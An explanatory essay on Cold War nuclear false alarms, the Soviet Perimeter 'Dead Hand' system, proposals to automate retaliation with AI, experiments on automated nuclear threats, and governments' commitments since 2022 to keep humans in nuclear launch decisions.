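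The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the duty controller still sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon centre's display then showed submarine-launched missiles. The numbers jumped from two to zero to 200, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

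NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Engineers concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Defense Secretary Harold Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

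Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the pattern did not look like an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such conferences routinely included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault and set off a second false attack warning, and bomber crews started their engines again.

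Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that during the 1979 alarm Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates may have confused two alarms. The November 1979 alarm began at 8:50 in the morning in Colorado, while the first June alarm came at night. The faulty chip could also have produced the number 2,200, though not 250.

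The best-known Soviet false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, soon after the country's early-warning satellites had entered service. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite centre near Moscow when his screen showed one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars, which could only have picked up the missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. There is no public evidence that Soviet forces went on alert.

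Relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. A presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger" during a NATO exercise in November, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015).

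Popular accounts say Petrov prevented a nuclear war by himself, but Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a decision to retaliate needed confirmation from several sources. The Russian government had a reason to present its system as safe, and Petrov gave his interviews many years after the event. His report probably made it easier for his superiors to dismiss the warning, but nobody can know what they would have done if he had told them it was real.

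### Two kinds of sensor, one set of computers

*Dual phenomenology*, the use of both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, helps prevent false alarms because the two kinds of sensor are prone to different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but not on a radar. A falling rocket body shows up on radar but has no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

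The United States had no such check in 1960, because its first operational warning satellite only reached orbit in 1971. Wainstein and colleagues record that supporters of the satellites wanted them partly to confirm or contradict the radars, and partly to increase the warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 27. But a second sensor can only confirm that missiles are flying, and would not have shown why the Soviet Union was firing missiles near the Kurils in March 1980.

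The two kinds of sensor were also less independent than they seemed. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. Data from the other radars, including those in the north that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles, went only to NORAD, which processed them and sent the results to the other three posts. Several sensors therefore fed a single set of computers, and the errors of 1979 and 1980 occurred in those computers or in the equipment that sent out the results.

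NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but there was no money for it. Afterwards it got a separate test site for $16 million. After the 1980 alarms it stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings, added a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving, and introduced automatic checks for messages that had changed on their way out. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack. Under the new rules they normally had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

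Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because starting bomber engines was a sensible precaution and an attack would have required many more steps. In 1985 testimony, summarised in its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events were still occurring despite the changes.

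### A base-rate calculation

Even a good detector gives mostly false warnings if attacks almost never happen. If real attacks occur at a rate of *a* per year, false warnings occur at a rate of *f* per year, and the detector never misses an attack, the share of warnings that are real is *a*/(*a* + *f*).

Nobody knows the true rates of nuclear attack and false warning, but suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the system gives two serious false warnings a year. Two is plausible, because NORAD officials told the senators that computer and communications faults might produce false data two or three times a year. Under these assumptions, about one warning in 2,000 is real (0.001/2.001). A machine that launched missiles on every warning would start a nuclear war by mistake after six months on average.

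Now suppose the government believes a warning only if two independent sensors report an attack at the same time. Each sensor gives two false warnings a year, each lasting ten minutes. Two false warnings overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, so each one from the first sensor creates a 20-minute window in which a false warning from the second would overlap it. These windows total 40 minutes a year. The second sensor's two false warnings are spread over the 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected number of overlaps is 2 × 40/525,600 a year, or one in about 6,600 years. Since the assumed rate of real attacks is one in 1,000 years, a double warning is real about 87% of the time.

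This large improvement depends on the two sensors having no common source of error. Suppose that once a century a fault in shared computers makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The fault then causes about 66 times as many false double warnings as coincidence does, and the chance that a double warning is real falls to 9%.

| What can produce a false warning | Assumed or calculated frequency | Chance that a warning is real |
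|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Twice a year | 0.05% |
| Two independent sensors | Once in 6,600 years | 87% |
| Two sensors and a shared fault | Shared fault once a century | 9% |
| Two sensors and a shared fault | Shared fault once a decade | 1% |

The chance that a warning is real stays above 50% only if shared faults occur less often than about once in 1,200 years. Showing this from experience alone would take about 3,500 years without such a fault, by the arithmetic of failure-free testing. NORAD had two faults in its common processing within seven months.

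Requiring two sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real launch. In 1966 and 1967 an experimental American system, which sensed missiles by their effect on radio signals, detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94%. If two independent sensors each had that success rate, they would both detect a launch only 89% of the time. A large attack would be easier to detect than a single test, but a government that waits for two sensors still accepts a greater risk of missing it and has less time to respond.

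The chance that a warning is real also rises in a crisis. If officials think there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack this week, and one sensor still produces two false warnings a year, a warning from it that week has about a one in five chance of being real. The faulty chip that caused false warnings in June 1980 would have been much more frightening during the Cuban missile crisis.

### What people added

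In 1979 and 1980 people mostly checked warnings against data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. They phoned other command posts, contacted radar sites and looked at the direct feeds from the sensors. These checks restored some of the independence between sources that the shared computers had removed. Software could do much of this checking, since a program can easily detect when the sensors are reporting nothing or when two command posts are receiving different numbers.

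People also judged warnings by what they knew about how an attack would unfold. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar site led to a threat assessment conference, which ended after seven minutes. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning. That radar came late in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected any missiles first.

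Petrov relied on an assumption that was not in the satellite data, that a real attack would probably begin with more than five missiles. If, for illustration, one real attack in 100 began with five or fewer missiles, and half of all false alarms showed that few, then seeing only five would make the odds of a real attack 50 times lower. A programmer could turn this into a rule, but an enemy who learned that the system ignored small attacks could begin with one, aimed at the country's leaders.

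Expectations about what a real attack would look like can also mislead people. Petrov's argument that a real attack would be large would not have helped officers recognize the false alarm of November 1979, because the simulated attack was large.

Officials at the time concluded that they needed to keep people in the system. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that "we must continue to place our confidence in the human element". Hart and Goldwater also expected more false alarms and wanted to rely on the collective judgement of the staff. People already held these roles before 1979, and the alarms gave officials a strong reason to keep the rule that a person must decide.

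### Why the record may flatter people

People caused some of the trouble by testing software on the live warning computers and designing test messages that looked like attack warnings. The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts agreed that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a false alarm.

Routine can make people careless. American duty officers held about seven display conferences a day between January 1979 and June 1980. None of the warnings was real, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right each time. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that false alarms were handled with a "complacency" that disturbed him, according to a document the National Security Archive found in his papers.

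None of the alarms available to study led to nuclear war, but if one had, the records might not have survived. Even without this problem, the evidence is thin, because the public record contains about a dozen serious American alarms from 1960 to 1980. If people had a one in five chance of making a disastrous mistake at each alarm, they would still have about a 7% chance of getting through twelve without making one.

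Better processing might therefore prevent more false alarms than better judgement. An automatic check on outgoing messages would probably have caught the fault of June 1980 before anyone at SAC saw the false warning. Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and recognise faulty sensors, though it may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

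Under the earlier assumptions, if better software cut each sensor's false warnings from two a year to one every five years, a single warning would be real about once in 200 times instead of once in 2,000. With two independent sensors, the chance that a warning from both is real would rise from 87% to more than 99%. But if a shared fault still occurred once a century, that chance would stay at about 9%. Running the same AI model on both sensors could even lower it, because a mistake in the model would be a new shared fault.

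### Perrow, Sagan and high-reliability theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The false alarms of June 1980 fit this description well. NORAD sent constant test messages as a safety measure, and a faulty chip made them look like warnings of an attack. NORAD then caused the second alarm while looking for the source of the first.

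High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where the work was dangerous but accidents were rare. They attributed the low accident rate to leaders who put safety first, constant training, backups for equipment and people, and a culture in which junior staff could act on a problem. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Followers of this theory could point out that command posts had several sources of data in 1980, rejected the false warnings within minutes and then fixed the faults they found.

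In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and mostly sided with Perrow. He argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if Soviet missile tests or a political crisis had happened at the same time. He also thought officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the system's design. NORAD's commander, for example, wrote in March 1980 that strict safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm, but the next alarms came less than three months later.

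High-reliability theorists can partly answer this, because the June fault was different from the earlier one and NORAD did not launch any fighters this time. The two sides disagree largely about how to interpret a near miss. Optimists see a false alarm that people caught as evidence that the safeguards work, while Sagan saw it as evidence that the system kept producing dangerous situations, some of which its safeguards might not catch.

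His view seems more convincing for nuclear warning. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns from small accidents, whereas warning staff have no real attacks to learn from. The danger also extended beyond one organisation, because Soviet officers who detected the American alerts might have raised the readiness of their own forces, and American officers could then have taken that as confirmation that the warning was real. When journalists asked the Pentagon about this possibility in 1980, an official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

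Both theories give reasons not to let software launch missiles on warning. High-reliability theory holds that safety depends on trained people who can stop an operation, and Perrow's theory implies that removing the pause before a launch would make the system more tightly coupled. In June 1980, that pause gave people time to look for the error while bomber crews started their engines and then switched them off.

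A government can avoid most of the base-rate problem by waiting for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, because other events are much harder to mistake for them. Around 1960 the United States planned a network of optical sensors, leased from Western Union, to detect such explosions. But a government that waits must make sure that a person or a machine will still be able to order retaliation after the explosions.

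## Whether automatic retaliation would deter an attack

A government that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates has little to fear from false alarms, but it gives its enemy a reason to kill the leaders first. Such an attack, called a *decapitating strike*, could leave hundreds of working missiles and nobody with the authority to launch them. The best argument for automating launch is that a decapitating strike would gain the attacker nothing if retaliation didn't need a leader.

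Suppose an enemy thinks that a surprise strike on the capital has a 60% chance of preventing any retaliation. In peacetime those are terrible odds, but in a crisis, with war apparently coming anyway, a general might recommend taking them. Now suppose the victim has a machine with a 90% chance of retaliating if its leaders are killed. The attacker avoids retaliation only if the strike succeeds and the machine fails, so its chance falls to 6%.

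The argument also applies to a leader who survives but has lost the will to retaliate. Once an attack has happened, firing back kills millions of people and saves few or none of the victim's own people. An enemy might expect a surviving leader to see this and hold back. According to Kirkus Reviews, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* describes Soviet commanders who worried that human operators would have pangs of conscience. A machine would carry out the threat regardless, so it might deter an attack. Many people find the idea appalling for the same reason, since the machine would still kill millions if deterrence failed.

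### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union is the only state known to have come close to building an automatic retaliation system. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. The first had transmitted the launch command to the second. The system being tested, Perimeter, went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). People often call it the Dead Hand, though some specialists use that name only for a fully automatic version.

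Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet missiles in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", probably after a conference between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks they might have sent it fairly readily, because it launched nothing. But it authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. A false missile warning like the one Petrov received could not have met these conditions.

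*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that made the system public, describes the next steps. Bruce Blair was a former American launch officer who interviewed Russians who had designed and run the system. A radio station near Moscow would send the launch order and unlock codes through a buried antenna to rockets that carried transmitters and were as far as 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets would pass over the missile fields and broadcast the order, and the nuclear missiles below would launch without any action by their crews. In the 1984 test, a rocket fired from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

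The sources disagree about how large a role people still had. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The Independent reported that other specialists considered his account unlikely but not impossible. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Hoffman's summary of his book, gives the crew a much bigger role. In his version, Soviet leaders planned a fully automatic system, then reconsidered and left the decision to three duty officers in a bunker deep underground.

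Testimony from one of the designers supports Hoffman. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, summarises an interview with Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently when he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of another general, and the trigger "was never realized". The interviewer worked from notes about nine years after the event, so some details may be wrong.

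A party document from 1985 also suggests that Perimeter was not fully automatic. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Oleg Belyakov complained in the document that nobody was paying enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could switch on in a crisis. He would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter already did this. Podvig, who runs the project, concludes that the Soviet system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

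Some of the disagreement is about what "automatic" means. On Podvig's account, Blair was right that missiles could launch without their local crews, but this automated only the delivery of an order, which somebody in the reserve command post still had to give. How much freedom that person had is unknown. Three officers instructed to turn a key when certain lights came on would count as humans in the loop, even if nobody had told them they could refuse.

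Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the automatic system was on, because a deterrent can't work on an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yet the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later said it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they received an ambiguous warning, they could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack turned out to be real.

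The most attractive argument for a system like Perimeter is probably that it would make launch on warning less tempting. This fits Podvig's account of a Soviet military that expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack but calculated that these could still destroy 80 American targets. But Surikov said in his interview that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and preferred to strike first. If he was right, Perimeter may not have reassured the leaders it was meant for.

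Russian officers say the system still exists. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on duty, and General Viktor Yesin, the force's chief of staff in the 1990s, later said it had been improved and was functioning. Hoffman also thinks it survives. No outsider has confirmed any of this, and the officers have an interest in making foreigners believe it. Podvig adds that today's procedures may differ from the Soviet ones, so even if Perimeter is running, it is hard to say whether three officers, or any, are still part of it.

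### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

The United States has never built an equivalent of the Soviet Dead Hand. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that it might have to, because Russia and China were developing weapons that would leave the president too little time to respond. These included stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles that could arrive six minutes after launch. Under their plan, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

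This proposal goes further than Perimeter, whose operators had to wait for explosions, because the software would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack.

Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their title. They listed three other responses to the shortage of time: forces that could better absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and weapons placed close enough to Russia and China to put their leaders under the same pressure. They thought all three had serious drawbacks. They also admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that software which had mastered Go through practice could not practise nuclear war. Their main concern, they wrote, was that nobody was dealing with the shortage of time. They have since repeated their call for a dead hand.

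O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) compared the idea to Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a secret Soviet doomsday machine destroys the world. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he was as keen as anyone on military AI but hesitated only over nuclear command.

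Much of the danger that Lowther and McGiffin describe comes from weapons that sensors detect late or not at all, and software can't respond to a missile that nobody has detected. Infrared satellites can detect the ordinary rocket that carries a hypersonic glider into space, but the glider then flies too low for distant radars to pick it up early. A system that saved time by retaliating before the radars confirmed the attack would be relying on one kind of sensor. Under the assumptions used earlier for false alarms, only about one such warning in 2,000 would be real.

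They are on firmer ground about command, because even submarines that survive a first strike need somebody alive to send them an order.

### Keeping people in charge after a decapitating strike

Governments have dealt with this problem in several ways without automating the decision. American presidents have a long line of legal successors, and one of them stays away whenever the rest gather in one place. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a general in the air at all times aboard a command aircraft called Looking Glass, ready to take over if the bases on the ground were destroyed. Today's command aircraft usually wait on the ground, which is cheaper but makes them less certain to survive a surprise attack.

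For much of the Cold War, the United States had rockets that could broadcast a launch order from space, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes their design as very similar to that of Perimeter's rockets. American crews launched theirs only on an order from a person, so the similarity is in how the systems transmitted a launch order.

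Another solution is to let more people give the order. Blair (2014) describes declassified documents in which successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. According to his earlier article, the typical conditions were loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same as Perimeter's. The arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed that they were still in force.

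Soviet leaders refused to delegate. Blair thinks delegation was unacceptable in a political culture that depended on control from the top, so they paid for deep bunkers and a machine. But if Hoffman and Surikov are right, the leaders didn't fully trust the machine either and ended up delegating to a very small number of officers, whom they authorised only in a crisis.

Delegation has its own danger because more people could start a war, by mistake or on purpose. An American general in 1962 who lost his telephone line and saw a bright flash would have had to work out whether the flash was a Soviet bomb. He could at least have contacted another base, checked the news or waited an hour.

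Britain needs fewer people with this authority because the prime minister decides in advance, in the letters of last resort. It has four missile submarines and has kept at least one at sea since 1969. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to all four captains. They keep it in a safe on board and open it only if they conclude that Britain's government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the usual options are for the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

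An enemy doesn't know what the letters tell submarine captains to do. Some prime ministers may well have told them not to fire, but an attacker would risk its cities by counting on that. Even a one in three chance of retaliation by a submarine full of missiles is a strong deterrent, so the added certainty of a dead hand seems to make little difference.

### Who would gain from it

How much a state gains from automatic retaliation depends on how likely its enemy already thinks retaliation is. If the enemy thinks it is 95% likely, a perfect machine can add only five percentage points, compared with 60 if the enemy thinks it is 40% likely.

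The United States is close to the first case. Several of its 14 missile submarines are always at sea, it has command aircraft and legal successors, and no enemy could expect to destroy all of them at once. Russia has more reason to worry because it relies more heavily on land-based missiles, keeps fewer submarines on patrol, and concentrates authority in a few people in Moscow. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. It also discusses whether AI could one day make submarines easy to find. If so, the United States would lose much of its advantage, while mobile missiles and command bunkers would still give Russia some protection.

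China used to resemble the second case, with a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States and tight party control over all of them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. China also has missile submarines and hundreds of new silos. These forces reduce its need for automatic retaliation, though a party that dislikes delegating authority might still prefer a machine to a general with launch codes.

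India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, has a small fleet of missile submarines, and said in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation. Its territory is also large enough that Pakistan would struggle to destroy the leadership and every launcher in one attack.

Pakistan probably has the strongest motive of the five. It has no ballistic missile submarines, and an Indian missile could reach its capital region within minutes. In May 2025, during a short conflict, India struck an air base in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But Pakistan would run a large risk of launching by mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistani officers waited and then complained. A system like Perimeter would not have launched, because there was no nuclear explosion,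 but one that fired on warning, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, might have treated the missile as the start of an attack.

### How rarely a machine would have to be wrong

Let *p* be the yearly chance of a decapitating attack without automation, *r* the share of those attacks that automation would deter, and *f* the yearly chance of a false launch by the automated system. If a false launch and a decapitating attack do equal harm, automation reduces the total expected harm only when *f* is smaller than *r* × *p*.

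Nobody knows how likely an attack is or how much automatic retaliation would reduce that likelihood, but suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year and automation halves it. Automation would then prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average, so the system would have to launch falsely less often than that to do more good than harm. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 years without a false launch.

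| Case | Yearly chance of attack | Share deterred | False launches must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 in 10,000 | One half | Once in 20,000 years |
| Same, but a false launch does twice the harm | 1 in 10,000 | One half | Once in 40,000 years |
| State with a secure second-strike force | 1 in 10,000 | One twentieth | Once in 200,000 years |
| State that fears decapitation | 1 in 1,000 | One half | Once in 2,000 years |

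These figures assume that only one side automates. If its enemy builds an equally unreliable system, either machine could start the war. A country in the first example would then face a yearly risk of three in 20,000 (one from a deliberate attack and one from each machine), up from two in 20,000 before either side automated.

A state can relax the requirement by leaving the system off most of the time, as the Soviet Union apparently did. If leaders switch it on for one week every ten years, and an attack could come only in those weeks, a limit of one false launch in 20,000 years becomes one in 2,000 weeks of operation, or about 38 years of running time. But failures would be more likely in those weeks than in any test, because forces would be on alert, communications would be overloaded and an enemy might be interfering with both.

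Officers inside the system help even more. Suppose they would stop nine false launch orders in ten but would also refuse one genuine order in five. If deterrence weakens in proportion, the system prevents one attack every 25,000 years instead of every 20,000. The machine can then acceptably produce a false order as often as once in 2,500 years, because the officers catch most of them. That is eight times as often as without the officers, for a fairly small loss of deterrence. Akhromeyev may have seen it roughly this way.

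Two unrelated false alarms are unlikely to meet Perimeter's conditions together, since an earthquake that resembles an explosion and a broken cable that resembles a dead leadership would rarely happen within the same hour. But a terrorist bomb or an accident with a warhead in Moscow could meet the conditions without any American attack, by producing a real nuclear explosion and killing the leadership. The sensors could not determine who was responsible. That uncertainty mattered less to the Soviet Union, which had one main enemy, than it would to China, which has to think about the United States, India and Russia.

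Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Astronomers expect an asteroid one kilometre wide to hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, so a false-launch rate that low would meet the requirement in every row of the table. The target was sensible, but nobody could show that the system met it.

### Threatening with a machine

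A government could use an automatic launch system to coerce other countries as well as to deter nuclear attacks. Political scientists compare nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver knows the first cannot swerve. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It would be easier to believe if a computer were programmed to carry it out automatically.

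Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether threatening automatic nuclear retaliation deters an attack. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, while in the other, AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should join the attack.

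In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read one of the two versions, with about half assigned to each. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20% against 10.9%). Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported defying him.

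The first experiment's wording may have contributed to its result, because it told participants outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left this out. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

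In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament took part in a later round of the experiment. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the non-automated one. Surprisingly, they did not find the automated threat more believable. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases and saw no greater risk of an accident with automation.

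This finding fits poorly with the theory that people back down because the machine makes the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Their August 2026 article sums up the study by calling automated threats more credible and more effective, but the results were less clear-cut.

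Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to fight for an ally. A minister in a real crisis would have days of advice and calls with the American president, and would not have read another version of the threat for comparison. The preprint, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), called Britain a harder test because it has its own nuclear weapons. The published paper calls it only a fair test, because Russia's history with Perimeter and its threats over Ukraine might make participants more willing to believe the story. The experiments show that automation could plausibly make a threat more effective, but the nine-percentage-point difference should not be used to estimate by how much.

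The biggest simplification is probably that participants knew the machine was on. In reality, a government could claim to have one switched on when it doesn't. Schwartz and Horowitz think the target only has to believe the claim might be true, and that a test or public announcement could make it more believable. A bluff would cost little and carry no risk of accidental launch. But an enemy would expect any sane leader to have kept an off switch, which would make the threat not much better than an ordinary one. The enemy might also believe the bluff and build a real machine in response.

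Public warnings of automatic retaliation have already begun. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Trump of the Dead Hand during a quarrel on social media, and Trump replied by announcing that he had moved two submarines. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders cannot tell whether a computer would launch that strike or an officer would do so under sealed orders.

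## Promises and laws that keep a person in the decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control nuclear weapons, or have endorsed the idea. Israel, which does not admit to having them, and North Korea appear not to have done so. Most of the promises date from 2022 or later and are a sentence or two long, so their exact wording matters. Some cover every important step towards a launch, while at least one would arguably allow a dead hand system.

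### What governments have said since 2022

According to the Arms Control Association, a commission advising the US government on AI recommended in January 2021 that nuclear states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In June 2022 Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems.

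That August the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where members assess how well the treaty is working. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper presents the promise as long-standing policy and never mentions AI. In October the Biden administration made almost the same commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, but promised a human "in the loop" instead of "human control and involvement".

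The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt the wording by putting the three-power promise in the draft of a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but removed it before publication. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected, some of whom worried privately that a rule requiring people to make nuclear decisions would make those decisions seem legitimate. In 2024, a summit on military AI in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that included the wording, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

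China had not endorsed the blueprint, but in November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A year later, China added in a white paper on arms control that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons must be under human control.

Three more statements followed in 2026. In February India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Russia reported to that year's NPT review that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. In May the Trump administration told the same review that it would keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions.

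### Deciding, executing and informing

A nuclear strike involves three stages that a promise could cover. Sensors, analysts and advisers inform the decision, a leader makes it, and officers and crews carry it out.

Biden and Xi's statement covers only the leader's decision. A government could keep this promise while letting software assess the attack, recommend a response and, once the leader had decided, send the order and fire the missiles. Arguably, the United States could even build the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed and claim that the president had made the decision by choosing the responses months before the attack. The Nuclear Posture Review would rule this out because it also requires a person to take part in executing the decision.

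| Statement | Deciding | Executing | Informing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summit blueprint, 2024 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act, December 2024 | Assumed | Yes | No | Statement of policy in law |
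| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India, February 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| US NPT report, May 2026 | Assumed | Yes | Yes | No |

"Assumed" means that the authors took it for granted that a person decides and wrote rules only for the other stages.

The promises about informing the decision are hard to take literally, because machines already process most of the American warning data. The three governments must think either that this processing isn't "critical" or that officers who check the results provide enough human involvement, but they have not said which.

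It is unclear what "in the loop" requires. The Department of Defense's 2012 definition is about choosing targets for weapons, but a program that filters radar data has no targets to engage. The 2026 version of the policy is looser because it leaves out the words "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the warning process might be enough. However, the administration may only have wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the policy as unchanged.

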